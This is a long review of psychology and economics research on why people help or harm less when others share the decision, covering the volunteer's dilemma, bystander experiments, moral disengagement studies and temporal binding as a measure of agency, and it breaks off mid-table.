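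When bystanders can see one another, their choices probably become more alike. If each student in the smoke experiment had acted independently and as readily as those who waited alone, 98% of the groups of three would have reported the smoke. In fact 38% did, about half the rate for a single person. People can also fail together without influencing each other. If all five technicians learned from the same manual that the warning light often comes on for no reason, all five may ignore it, and adding a sixth with the same training would help little.

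### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that offers a different explanation for why people help less in groups. Each of n players decides whether to help without knowing what the others will do. Helping costs c, and if at least one player helps, everyone gains b, which is larger than c. A player who helps is therefore certain of b − c, while one who doesn't gets b if someone else helps and 0 otherwise. Helping is the better choice only when nobody else helps.

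The best outcome is for exactly one player to help, but strangers who can't communicate have no way to agree on who that should be. If they are all alike, we would expect each to hold back with the same probability, q. For this to be stable, helping and holding back must be equally good on average, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. A player who holds back gets nothing only if all n − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). So

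b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

and therefore

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody helps if all n players hold back, which has probability q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose helping costs a quarter of what each person gains, so that c/b = 0.25. A lone player always helps, since b is more than c. With two players, each holds back with probability 0.25, and the chance that nobody helps is about 0.06. With five, each holds back with probability 0.71, and the chance that nobody helps is 0.18. As the group grows further, this chance approaches 0.25.

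A larger group is more likely to fail, even though it contains more potential helpers. This is because a player finds helping and holding back equally attractive only if the chance that all the others hold back is c/b, whatever the size of the group. The group fails only if she holds back as well, and she is more likely to do so in a larger group.

The values of b and c are the same in every group. If b represents how much a person cares that the victim gets help, a player in a group of five cares as much as a lone player, but her probability of helping is 29% instead of 100%. The model therefore produces a group-size effect with no change in felt responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility would instead mean a lower b in larger groups.

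### How people play the game

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory with groups of 2 to 12 people and with c/b set at 0.25, as in the example above. As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of what the model predicts.

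The researchers explain this with a version of the model that allows for errors, called a quantal response equilibrium. Players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the payoffs are similar. These errors move everyone's choices towards 50:50, so they lower the rate of volunteering in pairs, where the original model predicts 75%, and raise it in groups of twelve, where it predicts only 12%. One mistaken volunteer is enough to save the whole group.

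*Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a reanalysis of the same data, uses a fitted model to estimate that people volunteer 67% of the time in pairs and 20% of the time in groups of twelve. At these rates, about 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of twelve would have no volunteer, whereas the original model predicts 6% and 22%.

The original model greatly underestimates volunteering in much larger groups. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly as predicted. In the group of about 100, the model predicts that fewer than 1% will volunteer, but 21% did. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and every group of 15 or more had at least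 one volunteer. Only 67% of groups of three had one at the lower cost, and 41% at the higher.

There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but the individual choices are still informative because everyone chose without knowing what the others did. People may not be able to work out how much less they are needed in a group of 100 than in a group of 15, or some may like to volunteer. Either way, the extra payments were wasted, since around twenty people in the largest group paid €5 when one payment would have been enough.

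### Waiting for someone else

In these experiments the volunteer also shares in the benefit. In an emergency the victim gains most, and bystanders benefit only if they care about the victim. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, designed an experiment closer to that situation. Eighty people in Copenhagen played as either bystanders or victims. A victim began with 20 points, worth real money, and lost one every second until a bystander helped, which cost the bystander 4 points. Bystanders chose in advance how many seconds they would wait before helping if nobody else did. Each played in groups of one, two and four bystanders.

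| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

The groups differed mainly in when people helped. Most people helped at once when alone, but when others could help, most chose to help later rather than never. Campos-Mercade argues that this counts against diffusion of responsibility. Feeling less responsible should make someone more willing to leave the victim without help, but it gives them no obvious reason to help after eight seconds instead of immediately, whereas hoping to avoid the cost does. The other usual explanations don't apply, since every bystander knew exactly how much the victim was losing and nobody could watch anyone else hesitate.

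This is good evidence that people wait strategically, but it doesn't rule out a fall in felt responsibility, which the experiment did not measure. Both explanations can be true at once, because a bystander who cares somewhat less about the victim, but still enough to pay 4 points, loses less by waiting longer for the others to help. The proportion who never helped was also ten percentage points higher with four bystanders than with one, which either explanation would predict.

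A few people in the groups chose to help only after 16 to 19 seconds, when paying 4 points would save the victim 1 to 4 points. Campos-Mercade suggests they did not want to see themselves as people who would never help, and hoped someone else would step in first.

The victims' results contradict the simple model, which predicts that larger groups will help less often. The model assumes that everyone would help if nobody else were going to, but about 30% of these bystanders consistently refused, even when they were alone. A victim with one bystander therefore has about a 30% chance of getting no help. With two bystanders, the chance that both are unwilling is 9%, and with four, the chance that all are unwilling is below 1%. These figures are close to the proportions of victims who received no help. For victims in larger groups, the lower risk that every bystander was unwilling outweighed the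 delay by willing ones.

In another experiment about giving money, Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, 2019) also found that people gave less often when others could give too, but that recipients ended up with more.

### When a group does worse than one person

If groups do better because some people are unwilling to act, the advantage should disappear when nearly everyone is willing. Campos-Mercade tested this in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020), a preregistered experiment with 378 people in Hamburg. Each recipient started with nothing and depended on one, two or three players, who had €10 each. If at least one of those players paid €3, the recipient received €5. After the first rounds, Campos-Mercade put the players into pools of six and told them how many people in their pool had paid when no one else could.

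Players who had paid when alone were less likely to pay in a group if most people in the pool had paid before. In groups of two, 52% of them paid, compared with 69% when few people in the pool had paid before. In groups of three, the figures were 40% and 60%. When each was again the only player who could pay, about 85% paid in either pool.

This result is harder to explain by diffusion of responsibility than an ordinary group-size effect, because the number of people sharing the decision stayed the same and only the expectation that someone else would pay changed. Diffusion could still explain it if people feel less responsible when their partners are reliable, but then the feeling would depend on what they expect others to do as well as on how many others there are.

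In the last rounds, players stated what they would do for each possible mix of people in the pool. If all six had paid when alone, a recipient was 18 percentage points more likely to get the money from one player than from two. If five had, the chances were about equal. If only one had, the recipient was 19 points less likely to get the money from one player than from two.

Campos-Mercade then looked at 80 studies from the 2011 review by Fischer and colleagues. In 32 of them, the victim was more likely to get help from a lone bystander, and in the other 48, from a group. On average, groups did worse than lone bystanders when more than about 80% of people would help alone. Campos-Mercade acknowledges that some of this pattern is a statistical artefact. If the lone participants in a study happen to be unusually helpful, the rate of helping alone will be high and the group will look worse by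 comparison, even if group size makes no difference.

If the pattern is real, adding people is most likely to do harm in a control room, where nearly all the trained technicians whose job is to press the button would do so when alone. Strangers in the street are probably less willing to step in, so a victim there has more to gain from a crowd.

Strategic waiting doesn't explain everything either. Campos-Mercade cites a 2007 experiment by Dana and colleagues in which players acted as if they cared less about a recipient when another player could also help. We would expect this if sharing a decision reduces felt responsibility.

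### Street conflicts on camera

Stepping into a real fight risks injury, not just the few euros at stake for bystanders in laboratory experiments. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied what people do in real conflicts, using surveillance footage from Lancaster (United Kingdom), Amsterdam (Netherlands) and Cape Town (South Africa). City camera operators had instructions to record every public conflict they noticed, from heated arguments to serious violence. From 1,225 clips, the researchers selected 219 that showed a conflict almost without interruption and began before any police arrived.

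Trained assistants counted everyone present as a bystander, except the two people between whom the conflict started. They recorded an intervention if a bystander made calming gestures, touched a person to calm them, blocked the two from reaching each other, pulled an aggressor away, comforted a victim or gave practical help to an injured person.

At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, 16 bystanders were present and almost four intervened. The intervention rate did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people in central Cape Town feel less safe in public. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18).

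Each additional bystander multiplies the odds that someone intervenes by 1.10, a small effect that compounds as the crowd grows. An intervention rate of 90.9% means odds of 10 to 1. With one more bystander the odds are 11 to 1, or 91.7%, and with ten more they are about 26 to 1, or 96%. Earlier estimates of how often anyone intervenes were lower and varied widely, from 11% of assaults in one set of official case files to 74% in another. Philpot and colleagues think that written records and observers in crowded bars miss much of what bystanders do.

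These results are compatible with the laboratory experiments because they answer a different question. Suppose each of four bystanders has a 30% chance of intervening, and in a crowd of sixteen each has only a 15% chance. If they act independently, the chance that someone intervenes rises from 76% to 93%, even though each person is half as likely to do so. Philpot and colleagues say their study doesn't test whether each person is less likely to help when others are present. They also point out that Stalder's reanalysis of the older experiments had already found victims more likely to get help from larger groups when the bystanders were apart.

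On average, about 23% of the bystanders in the footage intervened. If each person had an independent 23% chance of intervening regardless of crowd size, every extra bystander would multiply the odds that someone intervened by at least 1.3, well above the observed 1.10. People may have been less likely to step in when the crowd was larger. Extra bystanders would also make less difference if there were some fights that nobody wanted to enter, however many people were watching.

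The data are correlational, so they can't show that extra bystanders caused the extra interventions. The researchers controlled for country and how long each conflict lasted, but larger crowds may gather at different kinds of conflict. The clips come from city centres full of bars and restaurants, where many bystanders had probably been drinking and may have judged the risks differently. They don't include the poorer areas around Cape Town, where violence is more common.

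The definition of intervention was also broad, since a single calming gesture was enough, but it excluded aggressive interventions. Shouted appeals to stop did not count either, because the footage had no sound. When the researchers checked 85 of the clips, they found only one in which comforting a victim was the only form of help. The definition of a bystander may matter more, because it included friends of the people in the conflict, who have more reason to step in than strangers do. The figure of nine in ten may therefore be too high for a victim surrounded only by strangers.

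## Sharing a harmful act: Bandura's experiment and its successors

The bystanders in the street footage at worst ignored harm that other people were doing. But people can also do harm together, as when several officials each handle part of an unjust deportation. Sharing the act might make less difference in such cases, because most people are more reluctant to hurt a stranger than to ignore one, or it might make more, because someone about to cause harm has more to gain from feeling that she isn't really responsible for it.

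### How people switch off self-reproof

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that self-censure ordinarily keeps people from harming others. As they grow up, people adopt standards of conduct and learn to judge themselves by them. Somebody who expects to despise herself for hurting a colleague usually will not do it, even if nobody else would find out. But self-censure works only when something activates it, and people can keep it inactive without giving up their standards, so the same man can be kind to his children and brutal to prisoners.

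Bandura lists eight ways people avoid condemning themselves for harmful acts. They can change how they see the act by giving it a moral purpose, using a euphemism for it or comparing it with something worse. They can obscure their own part in it by displacing or diffusing responsibility. They can also play down the consequences, dehumanise the victims or blame them for what happens.

Bandura considers three of the eight mechanisms more powerful than the rest, including diffusion. These three change how people see the act, and people who believe they are doing good can take pride in it, whereas disowning responsibility only stops them feeling bad. He also cites a 1970 experiment as evidence that even a strong sense of responsibility restrains people only weakly when they can't see the harm they do.

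According to the theory, people who feel less responsible expect less self-reproof and so do more harm. But if people did the harm first and looked for excuses afterwards, those who had done the most harm would also report the least responsibility. Bandura's account allows for both. He thinks people usually start with mild acts that cause them tolerable discomfort, and that their self-reproof weakens with repetition until they can do things they once found abhorrent. An excuse invented after the first act could then permit the second. Researchers therefore need to know whether the harm or the low felt responsibility came first, as well as whether the two go together.

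### The 1975 shock experiment

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested the idea in 1975. Participants acted as supervisors of a group of problem solvers and could punish poor performance with electric shocks of varying strength, though nobody actually received a shock. Some supervisors decided the severity of the punishment alone, while others decided it jointly as a team. The experimenters also arranged for supervisors to hear the problem solvers described in humanising, animal or neutral terms. Each supervisor had ten occasions to punish.

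Bandura reports that supervisors chose stronger shocks when they shared the decision, and that they treated dehumanised people more harshly than humanised ones. The shocks were strongest when a team punished people it had heard described as animals. That condition would be the harshest even if the effects of diffusion and dehumanisation simply added up, so the result doesn't show that they strengthen each other. They would do so only if sharing the decision raised the shocks more for dehumanised people than for the others.

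The experimenters also varied whether punishment worked. For some supervisors, a shock consistently led to better performance, while for others it usually led to more failures. Supervisors remained lenient towards humanised people even when shocks worked. They rapidly became harsher towards dehumanised people when shocks did not work. Bandura thinks they took each failure as further proof that these people deserved punishment. If he is right, supervisors formed some of their justification after doing harm, and it encouraged them to do more.

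The closest measure of felt responsibility was what supervisors said about punishing. Those personally responsible for humanised people rarely made excuses, and all disapproved of harsh punishment. Those who had punished dehumanised people as a team often defended it. Across the experiment, people who made excuses gave stronger shocks than people who disapproved. But approving of punishment is different from feeling only partly responsible for it, and anyone who has just given a stranger ten shocks has a reason to think the shocks were justified.

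Sharing the decision also changed how much each supervisor could affect the result. If a team of three gives the average of the levels its members choose, one member has to choose three steps higher to raise the shock by one step. A supervisor who thinks that level 5 is right, and expects the other two to choose 4, has to choose 7 to get it. She would then be choosing a higher level to offset her teammates' choices, not out of cruelty. A lenient supervisor who expects harsher teammates would likewise choose a lower level than she wants, so this effect would raise the average choice only if most supervisors expected their teammates to choose levels that were too low.

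It also matters how many people receive the shock. If the team's average goes to one person, each member has a third of the influence that a lone supervisor has. If it goes to three people, one extra step by one member adds a third of a step to each of three shocks, which is the same total harm as a lone supervisor adds by shocking one person one step harder. A supervisor who felt less responsible might be right about her influence in the first case, but in the second she would be overlooking the harm to two of the three people.

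Shared decisions are also harder to trace to one person. Bandura wrote in 2002 that collective action provides anonymity, and a supervisor whose choice is hidden in a joint decision has less reason to fear what others will think of her. She might then punish more harshly while feeling just as responsible. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from diffusion of responsibility, and no direct replication appears to have been published.

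Edward Diener and four colleagues published a related experiment with 64 students in the same year. Altering who was responsible for the participants' behaviour increased physical aggression and, according to Bandura, so did giving the behaviour a sanitised label. The experiment supports the general theory with a different method, but it relieved participants of responsibility rather than dividing it among equals.

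### Stealing sweets on Halloween

A year later, Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976) separated the effects of anonymity and responsibility in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*. On Halloween, 1,352 children in Seattle visited houses where a woman told each child to take one sweet and then left the room. A bowl of pennies and nickels stood near the sweets, and an observer watched through a hole in a backdrop.

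The woman asked the children for their names and addresses at some houses and let them remain anonymous in their costumes at others. She also told some groups that she would hold the smallest child responsible if any extra sweets went missing. The researchers expected this to make the other children more likely to steal. The table shows the proportion of children who took extra sweets or money.

| Whom the woman could identify | Child alone | Ordinary group | Group with the smallest child responsible |
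|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21.4% | 57.2% | 80.0% |
| Only the smallest child | – | – | 27.3% |
| Everyone | 7.5% | 20.8% | 10.5% |

Children stole more in groups than alone, and copying was only part of the reason. Among anonymous children, 57.7% of those who reached the bowls first in their group stole, although they had nobody to copy. But the children had chosen whether to go out alone or with others. Those who went alone may have been older or more obedient, so we can't be sure the group caused the difference.

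The researchers randomly assigned houses to the anonymity and responsibility conditions. When nobody could be identified, putting the smallest child in charge raised stealing from 57% to 80%, as they had predicted. But when the woman knew everyone's name, stealing was about half as common with a child in charge as without one. Only six of the 57 children stole, so the drop could be due to chance, but the result is still far from the predicted increase.

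Naming a responsible child did not encourage stealing in every case, as it should have if children stole because somebody else would have to answer for it. Diener and colleagues suggest that the children didn't want to get a friend into trouble. In the anonymous groups this was no concern, because the woman could not find even the child she had put in charge, and her announcement may have made that obvious. The groups in which she knew only the smallest child's name fit this explanation. The other children could have stolen without risk to themselves, yet they stole about half as often as children in ordinary anonymous groups.

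These results are less precise than the large number of children suggests. The study used only 27 houses, and in about 85% of groups other children followed the first child's example, so the children's choices were far from independent. No one asked the children how responsible they felt. The pattern makes more sense if the children were thinking about who could get into trouble than if they were dividing responsibility among themselves.

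### The questionnaire

Bandura and colleagues measured moral disengagement directly by giving their 1996 questionnaire to 799 children in a town near Rome. It had 32 statements, four for each of the eight mechanisms, and the children rated their agreement with each on a three-point scale. The researchers also asked the children, their mothers, teachers and classmates about the children's behaviour.

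Children who accepted more of the excuses tended to behave worse. Among those in junior high school, the total score correlated at 0.45 with the delinquent acts the children admitted to and at 0.27 with those their mothers reported. The first figure may be too high, because a child who is frank about stealing may also be frank about excusing it, and the second may be too low, because mothers don't know about everything their children do.

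The link was much weaker for excuses about responsibility. The researchers combined the statements on diffusion and displacement, and found a correlation of 0.19 with delinquency and 0.16 with aggression. These answers therefore account for less than 4% of the variation in either behaviour. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.34 for statements that made harm look acceptable, and 0.39 and 0.33 for statements that degraded or blamed the victims. This matches Bandura's view that disowning responsibility is not the most powerful mechanism.

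The wording of the statements may also be partly responsible. One says that a child who played only a minor role in a group's wrongdoing does not deserve the blame for it. Many conscientious adults would agree, at least if "blame" means blame for all of it, so agreement isn't a clear sign that a child has switched off her conscience. The statements on displacement mention bad living conditions, lack of discipline and the influence of friends, but none describes an order from someone in authority, the central case in Bandura's theory.

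It is also doubtful that the questionnaire can isolate diffusion. The answers formed a single statistical factor, a general readiness to accept excuses, which accounted for 16% of the variation in them. A 2004 study of African American single-parent families also found a single factor, according to *Moral Disengagement*, an online overview of the evidence. So a child who scores high on diffusion may just accept excuses of every kind.

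The researchers measured everything over several days, so the data can't show whether the excuses or the bad behaviour came first. A statistical model in which disengagement increases delinquency by reducing guilt fitted the data well, while two rival models that began with an aggressive temperament fitted badly. But neither rival covered the simplest alternative, in which children misbehave and then adopt beliefs that excuse it, as a boy who has taken a bicycle might then agree that taking one is just "borrowing".

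Bandura and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that experiments support the direction they propose. But these are largely the experiments in which, by their own account, nobody had measured disengagement. The experiments show that changing the conditions changes behaviour, but not whether it does so by first changing how responsible people feel, which the questionnaire was supposed to help establish.

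### Execution teams

Some American prisons divide an execution into small tasks. Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes a team in which one officer straps down the left leg and another the right. Two more each secure an arm and part of the torso, and a fifth secures the head. A guard at San Quentin prison who had strapped down legs at 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner."

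Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of staff at prisons in three southern states: execution teams, support teams who comforted the families of the victims and of the condemned, and guards who had no part in executions. An article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, reports 246 interviews and a questionnaire of 19 statements, one of which was that murderers have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes.

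The execution teams disowned personal responsibility more than the other groups did. They also scored highest on dehumanising the condemned and on moral, social and economic justifications. The support teams scored lowest on moral disengagement, and the uninvolved guards fell in between.

The job may have attracted people who already held these views. *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, in Psychiatric News, reports that Michael Osofsky had earlier spoken to 50 death-row staff, most of whom worked there by choice. Somebody who thinks the death penalty is wrong is unlikely to volunteer to carry it out. Several of the statements are ordinary arguments for capital punishment, so the execution teams would probably have scored higher on their first day.

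Some evidence suggests that the work itself changes people. Bandura writes that support staff moved from rejecting moral disengagement to adopting it as they took part in more executions. He attributes this to what they heard from victims' families about the murders. That would explain a harsher view of the condemned, but it has little to do with sharing a task. If the researchers compared experienced staff with newcomers instead of following the same people over time, the difference could also have arisen because the most troubled staff left.

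The San Quentin guard recalled that strapping down legs didn't bother him at the time, but he would think about it after he got home. Eventually, he said, "it was just another job". One man's memory is weak evidence, but it suggests that his small role did not prevent him from reproaching himself at first, and that he did so less with repetition. Another officer was upset to find that later executions no longer affected him as the first one had.

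Even if disengagement helps people carry out executions, we can't attribute that effect to the division of the work, because execution staff also displaced responsibility by saying that judges and juries had made the decision, and some said that the Bible supported execution. To isolate the effect of the small tasks, researchers would have to compare these teams with executioners who did the whole job alone.

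### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) designed an experiment in which the harm was real and each person's influence was easy to calculate. In the baseline condition, each participant decided alone whether to take money and have a mouse killed or give up the money and save the mouse. In the main condition, eight people chose at the same time, without knowing what the others would do. If even one chose to kill, all eight mice died.

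In this game, a participant is decisive only if all seven of the others refuse to kill. If each of them chooses to kill with probability k, independently of the rest, the chance of this is

(1 − k)^7

With k at 0.5, it is 1 in 128. But if the participant is decisive, her choice costs eight lives and not one. The expected number of extra mice that die because of her is therefore

8 × (1 − k)^7

which is about 0.06 when k is 0.5. In the baseline condition, it is exactly 1. Since anyone who chooses to kill gets the money, a participant who thinks that half the others will kill can take it at almost no expected cost to the mice.

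If she expects few of the others to kill, the same calculation gives her more reason to refuse than she would have alone. With k at 0.1, the expected number of extra deaths is 3.8. Killing adds the same expected number of deaths in both conditions when k is about 0.26. People who care only about the number of deaths should therefore be more willing to kill in the group than alone if they expect more than about a quarter of the others to do so, and less willing if they expect fewer. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because everyone who kills in the belief that the mice will die anyway makes their deaths more likely.

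A significantly larger share of participants chose to kill in the groups of eight than in the baseline condition. Falk and colleagues then repeated the comparison in a second experiment with a charity instead of mice. In an earlier version of the work, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech found that the likelihood of killing depended on how decisive participants believed they were. They also found that the group effect grew when they ran the experiment a second time. We would expect this if people were learning how rarely a single refusal saves anything, though practice might also have made killing easier.

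Many more mice died under the group rule, but this was mostly a result of the rule itself, so the number of deaths is weak evidence about anyone's morals. If 30% of people choose to kill when alone, 30% of the mice die. If the same people make the same choices in groups of eight, about 94% of the mice die, because most groups contain at least one person who takes the money. The relevant evidence is the rise in the proportion of people who chose to kill.

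Falk and Szech conclude that beliefs about being decisive were a main cause of the results. These beliefs could themselves be excuses, since a participant who wants the money has a motive to persuade herself that somebody else will kill the mice anyway. Falk and Szech therefore also asked uninvolved observers, who had nothing to excuse. This check is sensible, but it doesn't rule out that participants who were willing to kill assumed others were too, so that their willingness produced the belief. Random assignment establishes that the group rule makes people more willing to kill, but the evidence that beliefs about being decisive explain this effect is only correlational.

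### Voting to take money from charity

If people behave worse whenever their choice is unlikely to decide the outcome, we would expect voters to behave badly. Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) tested this prediction in three experiments with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *Voting and (im)moral behavior*.

In the first, 574 students in Sweden chose between 63 kronor (about $7.50) for themselves and 20 doses of measles vaccine for children in need. Some chose individually. Others voted in groups of 49, and everyone in the group got whatever the majority chose. Of those who chose individually, 21.1% chose the money, compared with 21.4% of those who voted. Given the sample size, voting could still have increased selfish choices by up to about seven percentage points.

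The second experiment, run online, put 704 people into groups of five, and each group had a fund of 150 tokens intended for charity. Members chose whether to take 30 tokens each or leave them, either individually or by a majority vote that applied to the whole group. They made this choice for four charities. On average, participants chose to take the tokens for 51% of the charities when deciding individually and 44% when voting. The difference was small but statistically significant, and in the opposite direction from what diffusion of responsibility predicts. Voters who thought their vote was unlikely to decide the outcome were no more selfish than other voters.

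In a third experiment with 705 people, each voter proposed an amount from 0 to 30 tokens, and the median proposal became the group's decision. Voters proposed about 0.4 tokens more than people who decided individually, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 1.9. Hansson and colleagues report no evidence that voting makes people behave immorally.

The mouse experiment, which these results seem to contradict, used different incentives. A participant who chose to kill was paid whether or not she was decisive, so a lower chance of being decisive made the harm less likely without reducing her gain. In the voting experiments, a selfish vote harms the charity and earns the voter money only if it is decisive. A lower chance of being decisive therefore reduces the expected gain and the expected harm equally, which gives somebody who weighs one against the other no reason to change her vote.

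If voters feel less responsible, on the other hand, they should become more selfish. When the group takes the money, each member gets her full payment but can share the guilt with everyone who voted the same way. The mouse and voting experiments therefore fit better with the idea that people respond to how much difference they make than with the idea that sharing a decision makes them feel less responsible.

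This argument has a weakness. Because a single vote rarely changes the result, a vote for the charity usually costs nothing, and people may enjoy casting it. That could have cancelled out a fall in felt responsibility, and it might also explain why voters in the second experiment were slightly more generous. Hansson and colleagues asked voters how likely they were to be decisive, which is different from asking how responsible they would feel if the charity lost its money.

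### Responsible without being decisive

Decisiveness gives odd results as a test of responsibility for shared harm. If two or more people in a group of eight choose to kill, none of them is decisive, because the mice would have died whatever any one of them did. If people were responsible only when they were decisive, nobody would be responsible for the deaths. In the control room, by contrast, all five technicians were decisive when nobody pressed the button.

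People do seem to think that responsibility shrinks in a group, though most would reject the conclusion that nobody killed the mice. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* reports experiments in which observers proposed less punishment for people who caused harm as part of a group than for people who caused it alone. This was true of both intended and accidental harm but not of failed attempts, which suggests that observers divided the blame for causing the outcome among the group, but not the blame for the bad intention. These are judgements about blame, not reports of felt responsibility, but they suggest that a group member who says she feels less responsible may be applying a common standard to herself rather than inventing an excuse.

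In a 2007 experiment by Dana and colleagues, two players each chose between a fair and an unfair division of money, and the unfair one took effect only if both chose it. Players chose the unfair division more often than people who decided alone. This result is harder to explain by a lack of influence over the outcome, because either player could guarantee a fair division. As with a vote, a player whose choice made no difference gained nothing by being selfish. Perhaps each player felt less responsible because the other could also have prevented the unfair division.

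## Whether judged time intervals measure the sense of agency

One reason to want an indirect measure of agency is that people who have done harm have a motive to understate their control when asked to rate it. Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) describe another reason in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*. Many researchers think the feeling of agency is so faint that even honest participants may report it inaccurately when they reflect on it.

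Temporal binding seemed to solve both problems, because participants judge only time.

### Reading a clock and estimating an interval

*Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) introduced the method with nine participants. They watched an on-screen clock hand that went round once every 2,560 milliseconds, passing a minute mark about every 43 milliseconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported where the hand had been when they pressed. In other blocks of trials, the press set off a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants reported where the hand had been either when they pressed or when they heard the tone.

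Suppose the hand is at 20 minutes when she presses and at 25.9 when the tone sounds. If her errors match the group's average, she will place the press at 20.5 when asked to judge the press, and the tone at 25.1 when asked to judge the tone. These positions are about 198 milliseconds apart, while the actual interval is 250. But people also misjudge single events, so the researchers subtracted the errors that participants made when the press or the tone occurred alone.

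They repeated the procedure with an involuntary movement. A magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch, and the tone followed 250 milliseconds later.

| Event judged | Average error when alone | Average error in the sequence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | 6 ms late | 21 ms late | 15 ms later |
| Tone after the press | 15 ms late | 31 ms early | 46 ms earlier |
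| Involuntary twitch | 83 ms late | 56 ms late | 27 ms earlier |
| Tone after the twitch | 15 ms late | 46 ms late | 31 ms later |

The judged times of the voluntary press and its tone moved 61 milliseconds closer together, while those of the twitch and its tone moved 58 milliseconds further apart. Researchers call the shift of the press "action binding" and the shift of the tone "outcome binding".

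In the other common method, participants estimate the interval directly, without a clock. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (Vogel, Jording and colleagues, 2024), participants pressed the space bar, and a dot or a beep followed after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. They then marked the length of the gap on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. In a comparison block, a tone replaced the key press.

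Suppose a participant sees the dot 450 milliseconds after her press and answers 380, but answers 430 when the same gap follows a tone. Her binding is 430 − 380, or 50 milliseconds. If she answered 380 both times, she would underestimate the gap by 70 milliseconds but show no binding. *The sense of agency in near and far space*, a 2026 commentary on methods, warns that some researchers confuse underestimation with binding. In a variant of this method, participants hold down a key for as long as they think the gap lasted.

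### From binding to agency

Researchers who use binding to measure the sense of agency rely on an argument like this:

- The gap between a movement and its effect seems shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary.
- This happens because a voluntary act brings a sense of agency with it, so binding tracks the sense of agency.
- Therefore, people who bind less in one situation than in another have less sense of agency in it.

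Researchers can infer a loss of agency from a loss of binding only if nothing else that affects binding has changed. Similarly, a fast pulse isn't proof that someone has been running, because coffee can also raise the heart rate.

Hoerl and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which binding reflects a belief that one event caused the other. People expect causes and effects to be close together in time, and this expectation shortens the gap they perceive. Acting voluntarily can strengthen the belief, because a person who picks an arbitrary moment to press a key, and hears a tone every time, has good reason to think the press causes the tone. Voluntary acts would then produce more binding than involuntary ones even if binding measured only beliefs about causes.

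### Whether voluntary acts bind more

The best evidence that judged time intervals measure the sense of agency is *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that combined 75 published studies of action and outcome binding. Action binding was modest and outcome binding was large, and both were stronger for more voluntary actions. In a separate meta-analysis, Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli (2025) found stronger binding when people chose their actions freely. This second meta-analysis covered 21 studies and more than a thousand participants, according to BIAL Foundation's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025).

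Chance is unlikely to explain an average over 75 studies, although the true figure could be smaller if studies that found no effect went unpublished. A flaw that many of the studies share is harder to dismiss. In the 2002 experiment, participants knew when they were about to press but couldn't tell when their hand would twitch. Haggard and colleagues suggested that surprise might have made the twitch and the tone seem further apart in time. If voluntary acts were also more predictable in most of the 75 studies, the average is a precise estimate of the combined effect of voluntary action and predictability.

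In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tried to separate intention from the sights and sensations that normally come with it. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and pressed a virtual button that triggered a tone. In another condition, they kept still and watched the virtual hand press the button while a device on their finger vibrated as before. In a third, the button went down by itself. Binding was equal in the first two conditions and weaker in the third. A follow-up confirmed that participants felt more agency when they pressed the button themselves.

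This result has not held up well. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran three versions of the experiment with 26 people each, and in every one participants judged the gap to be shorter when they pressed the button themselves. The last version followed the original procedure closely and replayed each participant's recorded hand movements. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected that participants in the original study had gradually begun giving the same middling answer in every condition, but their data didn't support this. They now think less accurate hand tracking may have blurred the original results, which is plausible but untested.

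They also conclude that intention drives binding, which goes too far. Participants who press a button feel their hand move, but those who watch a virtual hand do not. The set-up could not remove this difference, as acknowledged in a 2019 post on the original team's blog, NeuroBanter.

*No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) compared three conditions. Participants pressed a key voluntarily, had their finger pushed down onto it by the experimenter, or observed two events, presented as tones or lights, without moving. In all three conditions, a cross disappeared from the screen before the first event, so participants always had some warning. Each trial ended with a tone in one experiment and with a light bulb coming on in the other, and 43 people took part in each experiment.

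| Study | Method | What replaced the voluntary press | Extra binding for the voluntary press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggard and colleagues | Clock | A twitch from brain stimulation | 119 ms |
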